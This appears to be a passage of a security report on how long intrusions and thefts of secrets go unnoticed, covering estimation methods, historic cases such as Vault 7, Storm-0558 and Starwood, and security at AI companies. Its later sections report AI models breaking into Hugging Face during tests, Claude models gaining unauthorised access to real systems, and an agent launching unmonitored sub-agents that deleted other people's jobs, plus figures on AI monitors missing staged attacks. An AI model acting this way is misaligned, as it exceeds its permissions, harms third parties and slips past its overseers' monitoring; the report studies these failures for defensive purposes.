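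Using more lists can help account for some kinds of dependence between them, and researchers have used the method to count victims of modern slavery and casualties of armed conflicts. But *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* warns that wrongly assuming equal chances of capture can bias the result in arbitrary ways. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) explains why no formula can fully correct this. An intrusion that had a 50% chance of being found counts as two in the estimated total. One that had a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as a thousand, so the estimate can depend on whether the lists happen to include such an intrusion. Populations with very different numbers of undetected intrusions can also fit the same data equally well.

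Johndrow and colleagues recommend estimating only the part of a population whose chance of being observed exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of one in ten, for example, this might give a sound estimate of the number of intrusions that investigators had at least that chance of catching. Intrusions by the most careful state hackers may fall below the threshold, and the estimate would not include them.

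### Old attacks in stored records

Another approach is to search old records using knowledge gained later. Bilge and Dumitras did this in *Before We Knew It* (2012) for zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before it is publicly disclosed. They searched the security company Symantec's records of about 300 million different files downloaded on 11 million real computers since February 2008. The records included harmless files as well as malicious ones, so they preserved traces of attacks that no security product had recognised.

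Bilge and Dumitras began with flaws that were publicly known by January 2012 and used Symantec's descriptions of malware to identify the threats that exploited them. They obtained the digital fingerprints of the malicious files from a separate database of antivirus detections, then searched the download records for those fingerprints. If a file had appeared on a computer before the flaw it exploited was public, they counted a zero-day attack.

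The study found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which were not previously known as zero-day flaws. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with a median of 8 months and a mean of 312 days. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. Public databases dated the first exploit for only four of the flaws, always within a day of disclosure, but the download records showed attacks at least eight months earlier.

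These durations differ from dwell times because they run until the flaw was disclosed, and because a downloaded file does not prove that the attack succeeded. They are also lower bounds, because the records began only in 2008. The longest attack, at 30 months, first appears in the first month of the records and may well have begun earlier. The records show no attack longer than 11 months on the ten flaws disclosed in 2008 and 2009, but they show attacks of about 16 months or more on seven of the eight disclosed in 2010 and 2011. Bilge and Dumitras take the long durations among the later cases as a sign that they may be underestimating how long such attacks last.

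Their results also allow a rough capture–recapture estimate. Of their 18 flaws, seven were also among the 31 that Symantec's analysts had reported for the same years. The formula gives 31 × 18 ÷ 7, or about 80 flaws, of which 38 were on neither list. The estimate is fragile. The analysts' yearly counts, as the paper gives them, add up to 43 instead of 31, which would raise the total to about 111. The automated search also could not detect malware that changed its fingerprint with each copy or attacks through websites, so the two lists partly covered different kinds of attack, which tends to make the estimate too high. Highly targeted attacks missing from both lists would make it too low.

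The study is good evidence that attacks can go unnoticed for a long time and still be present in stored records. It cannot measure π, because Bilge and Dumitras started their search from flaws that were already public. An attack through a flaw that nobody ever disclosed would have left a file in the same records, but they would have had no reason to look for it.

### What could bound the never-found share

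This argument leaves the number of undetected thefts unknown. No list of detected thefts could refute a claim that there are thousands of undetected ones. But the algebra that allows π to be 90% also allows it to be zero, and not knowing a number is no reason to think it is large. Someone who believes that most intrusions are never found needs evidence, and so does someone who believes that almost all of them are found.

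It helps to consider π separately for each type of intruder. Ransomware gangs announce themselves, so π must be close to zero for their completed attacks, but it could be much higher for spies. Suppose criminals carry out 80% of intrusions and 5% of theirs are never found, while spies carry out 20% and 60% of theirs are never found. The overall π would be only 16%, and spies would make up less than 10% of the discovered cases.

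Intelligence agencies have a limited number of skilled hackers, which also limits how large π can be for state intrusions. If it were 99%, 100 discovered intrusions would imply 10,000 in total. The limit is loose because nobody outside those agencies knows how many operations they run, but it rules out the most extreme values of π wherever investigators have found a substantial number of cases.

Better bounds have to come from lists of intrusions compiled without the victims' help, such as the ones attackers keep. If the police seized a gang's records and found 50 victims, of whom 20 already knew about the break-in, the share undiscovered at that date would be 60%. A gang that gets caught may be careless in other ways, so the figure for better intruders would probably be higher. Researchers can sometimes study attackers' tools without relying on victims to notice an attack. For *Zero Days,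 Thousands of Nights*, RAND obtained rare access to a private collection of zero-day flaws and measured how long they lasted and how often other people found the same ones. That is evidence about undiscovered flaws, not about undiscovered thefts.

The people who run staged intrusions know exactly how many there were, so they can measure what share a security team misses during the test. That share applies only to intruders about as skilled as the testers. Real thefts that surface after many years set a minimum for how many were hidden a year earlier, because a count of known cases at that time would have left them out.

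## Thefts discovered years later and how they came to light

The table lists seven of the best-known thefts that stayed hidden for a year or more before coming to light. In several of them, the thieves took chip designs, source code or secret tools, which are about the closest parallels to model weights in the public record.

| Victim | Start | Victim learned | First sign | What was taken | Cause established? |
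|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nortel, telecoms | 2000 | 2004 | Odd downloads under an executive's name | Research reports, business plans, emails | Partly: seven stolen passwords |
| Yahoo | August 2013 | November 2016 | Police passed on a third party's files | Data on 3 billion accounts | No |
| Starwood, later Marriott | July 2014 | September 2018 | Alert on a database | 339 million guest records | Yes |
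| CIA | Spring 2016 | March 2017 | WikiLeaks announced it had the tools | Hacking tools | Largely: an employee on an unmonitored network |
| NXP, chipmaker | Late 2017 | January 2020 | Another victim's investigation | Chip designs | Largely: reused and guessed passwords |
| Microsoft | Unknown, perhaps 2021 | June 2023 | A customer saw unusual mailbox access | A signing key | No |
| F5, network equipment | Not announced | August 2025 | Not announced | Source code, details of unfixed flaws | Not announced |

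The delay between theft and discovery, where both dates are known, ranges from about a year at the CIA to about four years at Nortel and Starwood. Nortel then took another five years to find spyware that the intruders had hidden on employees' laptops.

### Tools that turned up on WikiLeaks

On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had hacking tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. The collection became known as Vault 7. The CIA's internal *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) describes the theft as the largest data loss in the agency's history. The task force concluded that an employee had copied the data in spring 2016, about a year before the agency noticed.

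The tools were on a software development network that had no monitoring of user activity and no robust audit of its servers. Users shared administrator passwords, could access old data indefinitely, and faced no effective controls on copying files to removable drives. The network still met all of the agency's requirements at the time, and the agency had certified and accredited it.

The task force told the CIA's director that if the thief had been working for a foreign state and nobody had published the tools, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It thought the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems, the specialised computers that its operational units ran for themselves. Nobody can check a judgement about something that did not happen, but this one comes from an intelligence agency with full access to the facts, writing in private about its own failure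 and with reason to be embarrassed by the answer. It became public only because prosecutors used redacted excerpts as evidence in a court case and a US senator then obtained them, according to the Office of Senator Wyden's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

Even after WikiLeaks had revealed the theft, the CIA could not determine how much had been taken. Its task force put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The difference between those figures is more than thirty times the size of the one-terabyte weights file in the earlier example.

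The files WikiLeaks published helped investigators narrow down what had been stolen. They came from two parts of the network, a store of source code and a site where staff shared documents. The task force was fairly confident that WikiLeaks did not have a third part, the "Gold" folder, which held the finished versions of all the tools. Gold was better protected, and at several terabytes it was harder to copy. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools when the newer ones in Gold would have been easier to exploit. This last reason applies only when a thief wants to publish. If a foreign intelligence service had taken the tools, the investigators would have had no published files to compare with the originals.

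### Yahoo and a third party's files

Yahoo learned of the theft of its users' data in November 2016, when police gave the company files that a third party claimed contained Yahoo user data. Mayer (2017), in *Prepared Statement of Marissa Mayer*, told the US Senate that Yahoo and outside experts had analysed the files and concluded that someone had most likely stolen the data in August 2013, more than three years earlier. Mayer was Yahoo's chief executive throughout that time. The files included names, email addresses, telephone numbers, dates of birth and scrambled passwords.

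The police gave Yahoo the files while the two were cooperating on a different, Russian-sponsored attack, which Yahoo had discovered in late 2014 and reported. An FBI official later described the 2013 theft as unrelated to the Russian one, according to NDTV's *Former Yahoo CEO Marissa Mayer Apologises for Data Breaches, Blames Russians*. Yahoo and investigators had worked together for about two years without noticing the earlier, larger theft.

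Yahoo also underestimated the size of the theft, at first believing that the thief had taken data on 1 billion accounts. In October 2017, more than four years after the theft, it announced that the thief had taken data on all 3 billion accounts it had at the time, as Nextgov's *Marissa Mayer Sounds Distraught Over Yahoo’s Massive Data Breach* (2017) reported.

Mayer, Yahoo's former chief executive, said the company had roughly doubled its security staff, employed teams of skilled hackers to attack its own systems, and paid outside researchers more than $2 million for reporting flaws. She had an interest in saying so, and her statement does not date each measure, so some may have come too late to matter in 2013. Even so, all three mainly find weaknesses that an intruder could use, and a company can fix many of those without learning that someone used one of them the year before.

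### A stolen key and an attentive customer

When someone logs in to an online mailbox, the provider issues a token, a piece of data that the mail server accepts as proof of identity. The provider signs each token with a secret key. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens without the victim's password.

A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, obtained a Microsoft signing key created in 2016. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the group use it to open business and government mailboxes too. From at least mid-May 2023, the group read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The fullest account of the intrusion is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024)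 by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and outside experts that examined major security failures.

The State Department discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft had not noticed. On 15 June the department's security staff saw unusual access to its mail systems. The next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written to detect unusual mailbox access, known as "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule depended on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, and few if any of the other victims had bought one. Even organisations that had the log could miss an intrusion, because the log was very large and few of them examined it closely.

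The alerts could have had an innocent explanation, and the same rule had raised false alarms before, but the State Department's staff contacted Microsoft that day. Microsoft first assumed that the group had used stolen passwords or compromised computers, and took another ten days to discover that someone was forging tokens with Microsoft's own key. Four months after the State Department's alerts, British Library staff looked at a similarly ambiguous alert, found nothing wrong and unblocked the account.

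Chance also helped expose the theft. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that an earlier disruption had probably forced the group to use less sophisticated infrastructure than usual, which was easier to identify once someone was looking. Microsoft also believed that the group had kept its list of targets short, weighing the value of more email against the risk of detection. The group could access essentially any Exchange Online mailbox, and it might have gone unnoticed for longer if it had not targeted the State Department.

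The stolen key was useful only against Microsoft's own servers, so each forged token gave Microsoft or a customer another chance to notice the theft. After Microsoft revoked the key, nothing legitimate used it, so every further attempt to sign a token with it exposed the thieves. A developer whose model weights were stolen would have neither advantage, because the thieves could run the weights without the developer's servers.

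### NXP, F5 and what the public hears

A breach at an airline exposed the theft from NXP, a Dutch chipmaker. In September 2019 hackers got into the reservation systems of Transavia, part of KLM. The security company Fox-IT investigated and noticed connections from internet addresses that belonged to NXP, according to van Gerven's *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP’s network for two years*. Chimera, a group that researchers link to China, had been inside NXP's network since late 2017. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) lists chip designs among the stolen material and reports that the group monitored employees' communications.

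Summarising an investigation by the Dutch newspaper NRC, Shilov reports in *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company* that the hackers started with login details from earlier leaks at other companies, then guessed passwords by brute force. They got round the second login check by changing the phone numbers attached to accounts. These methods were ordinary, yet the intrusion went unnoticed for about two years.

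Fox-IT and its parent company, NCC Group, came across the NXP intruders in numerous investigations and found that they had sometimes stayed in a victim's network for as long as three years, according to SC Magazine's *Hackers hijacked cloud accounts of high-tech and aviation firms*. When a group attacks many organisations, each can learn from what the others' investigators find. An AI company would benefit less if its intruder used separate tools and servers for that one job, which a state might well think worth the expense.

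NXP disclosed its break-in early, but in a way that was of little use to outsiders. In its annual report for 2019, it told investors that in January 2020 it had learned of "a compromise of certain of our systems". It said it was still evaluating what data was affected and did not believe the compromise had caused material damage. The passage appears among pages of risks, including recessions, epidemics and falling chip prices. NRC published the details in November 2023, almost four years after NXP had found out.

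In October 2025 F5, an American company whose equipment manages traffic on many large networks, told investors in a filing that a state-backed intruder had gained long-term access to some of its systems and downloaded files. The files included source code for its main product line and information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed or disclosed. F5 had learned of the intruder on 9 August, and the US Justice Department had approved a delay in announcing the theft. The filing gave neither the date of the break-in nor the sign that led to its discovery, so the case is better evidence about the kind of material states steal than about how victims find out.

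A theft of model weights could be missing from the public record because the victim knows about it but hasn't disclosed it. NXP and F5 didn't disclose their breaches at first either. Where possible, the delays in the table run until the victim discovered the theft, and the public often found out later.

### Two intrusions found from the inside

When Marriott bought the Starwood hotel group in 2016, it did not know that an intruder was already in Starwood's systems. The most detailed account is a 2024 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, *In the Matter of Marriott International, Inc*. The complaint's claims are allegations, which Marriott settled, but the dates and technical findings come from forensic investigators.

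The intruders compromised a public-facing Starwood web server on about 28 July 2014. Over the next four years they collected administrators' passwords and moved through the network, putting malware on more than 480 systems at 58 locations. On 7 September 2018 a monitoring system detected an attempt to export guest data. The alert covered certain database tables that held payment card details, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, which summarised the British regulator's findings. The intruders might never have triggered it if they had avoided those tables. The contractor that ran the database told Marriott the day after the alert.

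Starwood had already had one good opportunity to find this intruder. A different intruder stole card details from its hotels for 14 months, starting in June 2014. The two were in the network together for about a year, though the FTC complaint does not allege any connection between them. Starwood told customers about the card theft in November 2015, and investigators examined the network. They found weak firewalls, poor access controls and a lack of multi-factor authentication, but not the other intruder, who stayed for almost three more years. Marriott spent the ten months before the takeover reviewing Starwood's security, including the failures behind the card theft, and missed that intruder too.

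Like Yahoo, Starwood found one thief and overlooked another. Investigators called in for a card theft look for the card thief, and they tend to stop searching once they can explain the evidence in front of them. An AI company that has just cleaned up after an intruder should not assume that investigators searched everything it owns.

Nortel, a Canadian maker of telecoms equipment, also discovered its breach internally. In 2004 an employee noticed unusual downloads that seemed to be the work of a senior executive, according to Dark Reading's *Nortel Breach Gave Hackers Access For Years, Report Says*. Hackers apparently based in China had been reading technical papers, research reports, business plans and email since 2000, using seven stolen passwords belonging to senior executives, including the chief executive's.

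The company changed the seven passwords. According to an account quoted by TechSpot, about six months later Brian Shields, who led the internal investigation, saw that a few computers were still sending small bursts of data every month or so to an internet address in Shanghai that the hackers had used before. Graham Cluley's *Nortel veteran claims Chinese hackers stole its data for nearly 10 years* reports that Nortel had meanwhile wound down the investigation because it was making little progress, and that managers did not act on Shields's recommendations. Mike Zafirovski, a former chief executive, said staff "did not believe it was a real issue". In 2009, according to Route Fifty's *Hackers roamed Nortel's networks for over 10 years* (2012), Shields found that spyware on laptops was sending email and other sensitive material to servers near Beijing over an encrypted connection.

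The evidence for Nortel is thinner than for the other old cases because these accounts all rely on a single 2012 story in the *Wall Street Journal*, which drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees, mainly Shields. The accounts also disagree about the first sign of the hack. Graham Cluley says the traffic to Shanghai exposed the hackers in 2004, but the passage TechSpot quotes puts that traffic six months after the first discovery. The second version fits better with the downloads that Dark Reading describes.

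If Shields is right, Nortel failed mostly because it was unwilling to act. The company knew about the breach, and one of its own employees was asking for more to be done. But it also lacked information, because managers who thought seven new passwords had solved the problem did not know the intruders were still inside. According to *Nortel was penetrated by hackers for decade* (2012), the spyware was so well hidden that Nortel needed years to establish how far the intrusion went.

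### Victims who never found the cause

Yahoo and Microsoft each discovered a theft but could not explain how it had happened. Mayer told the Senate that neither Yahoo nor its outside experts had been able to identify the intrusion behind the 2013 theft. Yahoo made potentially affected users change their passwords and took other steps to secure accounts. These were sensible measures against whoever held the data, but Yahoo still did not know which security weakness to fix.

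Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 had obtained the key, ranging from an insider who copied it when it was created to a quantum computer able to break the encryption. The Cyber Safety Review Board was told that, for each hypothesis, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it happened now. The investigation was still going on nine months later.

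Microsoft mainly suspected that Storm-0558 had taken the key during an earlier intrusion. The group had compromised the computer of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company that Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login, and between April and August 2021 the group used the engineer's account to get into Microsoft's corporate network, where it looked for documents about identity systems. If it took the key then, Microsoft did not know for about two years. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, a month before that intrusion began. But the link is an inference, based mainly on the fact that Microsoft knew of no other intrusion by this group into its network. That does not rule out an intrusion Microsoft failed to detect.

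In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the key had been exposed. It said that a system had crashed in 2021 and that the key had been included in the crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved for engineers to examine. Somebody had then moved the dump to a less protected network, where the compromised account could reach it. Soon after publishing this, Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct the public version until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. For six months its customers had reason to think that Microsoft knew how the key had been stolen.

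The Cyber Safety Review Board considered the loss of a key far more serious when the victim does not know how it was taken, because the victim then cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness that allowed the theft. Microsoft also could not rule out that the group had taken other keys or sensitive data.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to late discovery. Microsoft had no logs that could show how or when the key was stolen, and the Board mentions a standard retention period of 30 days, which would have been far too short for a theft in 2021. It was nearly too short for the email intrusion as well, and the Board heard that the forged tokens may have been in use before the earliest date Microsoft published. Delay does not always destroy the evidence, though. Four years after the Starwood break-in, investigators could still identify the server and date the intrusion to within about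 a day. They had more trouble determining what the intruders took. The FTC blamed inadequate monitoring and logging for both the years without detection and the company's inability to determine what data was stolen.

So a victim can know how an intruder got in without knowing what was taken, or the reverse. The CIA's investigators had a likely culprit and a list of weaknesses, but only a very wide estimate of how much was stolen. Microsoft knew exactly which key it had lost, but not how. Neither kind of knowledge is obviously more useful to an AI company. A developer that knew how an intruder got in could fix the weakness but would not know whether a rival state had its model, while one that knew its model had been stolen could warn the government but would still be exposed to further theft.

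### Reform after a late discovery

Microsoft changed its practices even without finding the cause. In November 2023 it announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. It also stopped reserving some detailed logs for customers who paid extra, a change the Cyber Safety Review Board wanted all cloud providers to make. In its March 2024 report, the Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and asked its chief executive and directors to publish a plan with deadlines. It suggested pausing new features until security had improved substantially. Joyce (2024), a Board member, reported in the post *Cyber Safety Review Board* seeing significant effort at Microsoft to improve its basic security and remove old technology.

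In January 2024, two months after the initiative began, Microsoft disclosed that Russian state hackers had been reading senior staff's corporate email. It later disclosed that they had also reached some of its source code. The Board took this as a sign that the company had not yet set the right priorities, though a two-month-old programme could hardly have prevented such an intrusion.

Reform was possible because the thieves' use of the key had exposed several faults unrelated to how they got it. Microsoft had stopped replacing old consumer keys in 2021, after a failed replacement caused a large outage, and had no alert for keys that were overdue for replacement. Its software accepted consumer keys for business mailboxes, and the company did not check for tokens that its own systems could not have produced. Microsoft could fix any of these faults without knowing anything about crash dumps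 or the engineer's laptop. A developer whose weights had been stolen would learn much less from the discovery, because the thief would be running the model on machines the developer could not monitor.

The outside review also seems to have mattered. The Cyber Safety Review Board said that Microsoft cooperated fully, yet Microsoft had told the Board that the errors in its public explanation were "not material" and left them uncorrected for months. The Board could also compare Microsoft with its competitors, which a company's own investigators usually cannot do. It found that Microsoft lacked protections that other large cloud providers had built in response to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. Google, for example, had rebuilt its identity system, while Microsoft had done less in response to the same warning. Researchers have linked at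 least one participant in Operation Aurora to Storm-0558.

The CIA's task force admitted that, after a series of breaches at other US agencies, the CIA knew which safeguards were necessary but was too slow to introduce them. What the task force called a "wake-up call" came only with the CIA's own loss. Its recommendations included splitting up access to hacking tools, so that no one person could reach them all, and strictly enforcing the rule that people see only what they need. Much of the report is still secret, and the published part does not show how many of the recommendations the agency carried out.

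According to Shilov, NXP strengthened its monitoring and tightened its controls on who could access data and move it within the company. Both measures were a good response to the break-in, but they came after the designs had been stolen.

The FTC finalised a settlement with Marriott on 20 December 2024, more than six years after the company discovered the Starwood intrusion (Liebermann, Pastore and colleagues, 2025, *FTC’s Consent Order Against Marriott*). It requires Marriott to run a comprehensive security programme and imposes obligations that last 20 years. Marriott had started making changes well before the settlement, but not quickly enough to stop the next thief. In September 2018, the same month in which Marriott discovered the Starwood intruders, someone began using stolen employee logins to copy guest records from Marriott's own network. The FTC says that this went on until December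 2018, started again in January 2020 and was discovered only that February, by which time the thief had accessed more than 5.2 million records.

### What seven famous cases can show

All seven victims eventually learned of the thefts, so the table can't be used to estimate how often victims never do. It doesn't show a typical delay either, because these cases are famous partly for how long discovery took. Mandiant's 14-day median is a better guide to ordinary cases, though it has gaps too.

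The known cases are also a biased sample of how thefts surface. Four of the six victims whose first sign is public heard from somebody else, or learned through something the thief or a publisher did. This is weak evidence about how most silent thefts surface, because cases discovered from outside are more likely to become famous. A theft announced by WikiLeaks is public from the first day, whereas a company whose own staff catch an intruder may never tell anyone. Six cases are also very few. In Mandiant's data for 2025, 48% of victims first heard from an outsider or the attacker. If each of six cases independently had that chance, four or more would come from outside about three times in ten, even without selection bias.

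Zeeman (2024), drawing on incident response work at Fox-IT, writes in *Invisible Intruders* that some people still treat digital espionage as a myth, while ransomware gets the attention of the media and regulators. Organisations that don't believe in digital espionage will spend little on looking for it, and the intrusions they miss can't be used as case studies.

The cases still show that organisations with money, expertise and strong reasons to protect their secrets, including an intelligence agency and one of the largest software companies in the world, can lose them without noticing. A list of known breaches can also be badly incomplete on the day someone compiles it. A list compiled on 1 January 2017 could not have included the Starwood breach, although the intruders had been in the network for 29 months, or the theft of the CIA's tools the previous spring. It could have included Yahoo's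 breach, but at only a third of its real size.

A thief of model weights could avoid most of the events that exposed these thefts. A state that wanted a model for its own use would not send it to WikiLeaks or let copies circulate until they reached the police, and it would not have to send anything to the developer's servers. The discoveries at NXP, Starwood and Nortel are more hopeful precedents, but they depended on an intruder who used the same equipment to attack someone else, or who stayed long enough to access a monitored database table or make an employee curious. A thief who copied one set of files and left would give the victim far fewer such chances to discover the theft.

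## How well AI companies detect intrusions

As of early December 2026, no AI company had publicly confirmed that an intruder had stolen the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. Intruders and insiders have accessed other things at these companies, including design discussions, engineering documents and an AI model meant only for selected customers. In cases where it is publicly known how the problem was discovered, the company's own monitoring rarely found it.

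### OpenAI's forum and Google's chip files

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had gained access to OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details of the company's AI designs from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed it was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

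If the intrusion began in 2023, OpenAI discovered it within about four months. OpenAI has not published when the hacker got in or how it detected the intrusion, so outsiders cannot judge its monitoring from this case. The case is better evidence about disclosure, since the public learned of the intrusion 15 months after OpenAI's staff did.

The theft from Google is better documented because the case went to trial. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until May 2023. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files in their first indictment. The files described the chips, machines and software in Google's AI data centres, and prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking model weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

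Google's monitoring caught Ding late and missed his earlier uploads. According to the indictment, Google detected an upload he made on 2 December 2023. He told a company investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had destroyed any non-public Google material he held. Google searched his past network activity only after learning, on 29 December, that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. The search found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old.

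Google could look back that far because it had kept the records. If it had kept logs for only 90 days, as many of Mandiant's clients do, it would have found the December upload but nothing from the main theft, which had ended almost eight months before. But documents are much smaller than model weights, so the case is weak evidence about whether someone could take a terabyte in the same way.

### An outside tip about Mythos Preview

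In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it thought could enable dangerous cyberattacks. It planned to release the model only to a limited number of companies. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune's summary of Bloomberg's reporting (2026). The group had guessed where to find the model, with help from information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

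Anthropic's August 2026 risk report probably describes the same episode, since the month, the model and the involvement of contractors all match. According to The Next Web's summary in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an outside tip led the company to a few contractors at data-labelling firms. They had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two. Nobody took weights or customer data.

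Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, but it had taken several weeks and outside help to find out. That delay was fairly typical of Mandiant's 2025 cases, where victims who heard from an outsider had a median dwell time of 25 days.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the contractors got access through a vendor's systems rather than Anthropic's normal service for customers. This may be why Anthropic's usual monitoring missed it.

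### Failures that surfaced some other way

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models undergoing tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but that on-call staff decided not to stop the run. The models compromised Hugging Face on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI linked the breach to its models on 20 July.

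Events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic had relied on its monitoring to detect models behaving this badly, and the monitoring had failed to do so. The review could find the incidents because the records still existed, as in Bilge and Dumitras's search for old zero-day attacks.

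In another case, according to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, an open-ended job on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, none of which were covered by the company's automated monitoring. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs. It believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check. If the agent had copied a file and deleted nothing, it would probably have gone unnoticed.

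In a longer failure, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where people hired through outside vendors rated and tested its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught, so people reviewing flagged conversations would not have noticed that any were missing. Although this was not an intrusion, a similar monitoring failure can hide one.

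Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could check them afterwards. A newer model searched everything that people had typed and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models' defences. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

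Anthropic appears so often here partly because it publishes its failures. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so the record is not enough to tell whether other companies detect more intrusions or just disclose fewer failures. Anthropic's failures happened on vendors' platforms, in test environments and in the use of AI agents, and it probably watches the storage systems that hold its weights more closely. But Anthropic had not considered vendors' platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report, and a company is unlikely to monitor a route well if it has not thought of it.

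### What Anthropic says about its weights

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the most detailed public description of weight security at a leading company. Eight of the ten controls it lists mainly keep intruders away from the weights or keep the weights inside the company's systems. For example, a second employee must approve requests for access, only approved devices can log in to systems that contain weights, and staff with special privileges must prove their identity again every hour. These controls can also help detect intrusions, since an employee who has to approve a request may ask what it is for.

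The other two controls relate more directly to detection. One is an egress limit, which Anthropic says makes copying "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. The other collects logs from across the company and automatically searches them for suspicious patterns. Anthropic does not give the size of the limit or the share of intrusions the search would catch. Its August report again lists ten controls, with caveats on six. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic redacted the caveats and did not identify the six controls, so outsiders cannot tell whether the egress limit is one of them.

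Anthropic says the controls are not designed to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, or "sophisticated insiders". The last category includes anyone inside the company who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access, however unsophisticated they are. Anthropic therefore does not claim that it can resist a state that takes over the account of an engineer who uses the weights every day. Some of the controls might still slow such a thief or reveal the theft, but Anthropic does not promise that they would.

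The exclusions for states and sophisticated insiders remained in August, when Anthropic said that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. It expected the problem to get harder because its weights are spreading to new computing sites, some less secure than others, and the models are improving faster than defences. Anthropic's measures against distillation may also make theft more tempting, because they make distillation, the main alternative, more expensive.

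Anthropic publishes some detection rates for misbehaviour by its own AI agents. In February, an AI supervisor checked at least a tenth of the agents' code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. It caught 91% of 187 subtle staged attacks in one test and 98% of 46 attacks in another. In real use, it raised about 10,000 alarms a week. Automated filtering and summaries made these manageable for a person, and a researcher read about 20 full transcripts a week.

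Those tests covered the supervisor but not the filter after it. By August Anthropic had a newer version of the system, and about 50 cases a week reached human reviewers. According to thezvi, the new version's filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true ones. If a supervisor catches 91% of attacks and a filter then discards half of the true alarms, reviewers see only about 46% of the attacks. These figures are for AI agents, and Anthropic's detection rate for human thieves could be higher or lower. But any company that searches its logs automatically has to discard most alarms before a person looks at them, and some of those may be real.

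### Outside assessments

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five Security Levels. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report, which Reuters could not verify independently.

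Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because an outsider cannot inspect an egress limit or test an alarm, but a reviewer could also miss weaknesses for the same reason and rate a company too highly. The rating is consistent with Anthropic's own description of its security, since SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and Anthropic says it is not yet equipped to stop the insiders with the best access to its weights.

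A rating just below SL3 does not show whether a company's monitoring is weak. The company may lack some of the automated detection that RAND expects at SL3, or it may have good detection but fall short on something else, such as control of its suppliers.

According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen says that better protection would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict employees' access. These steps could slow the development of new models. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies should be required to do much more.

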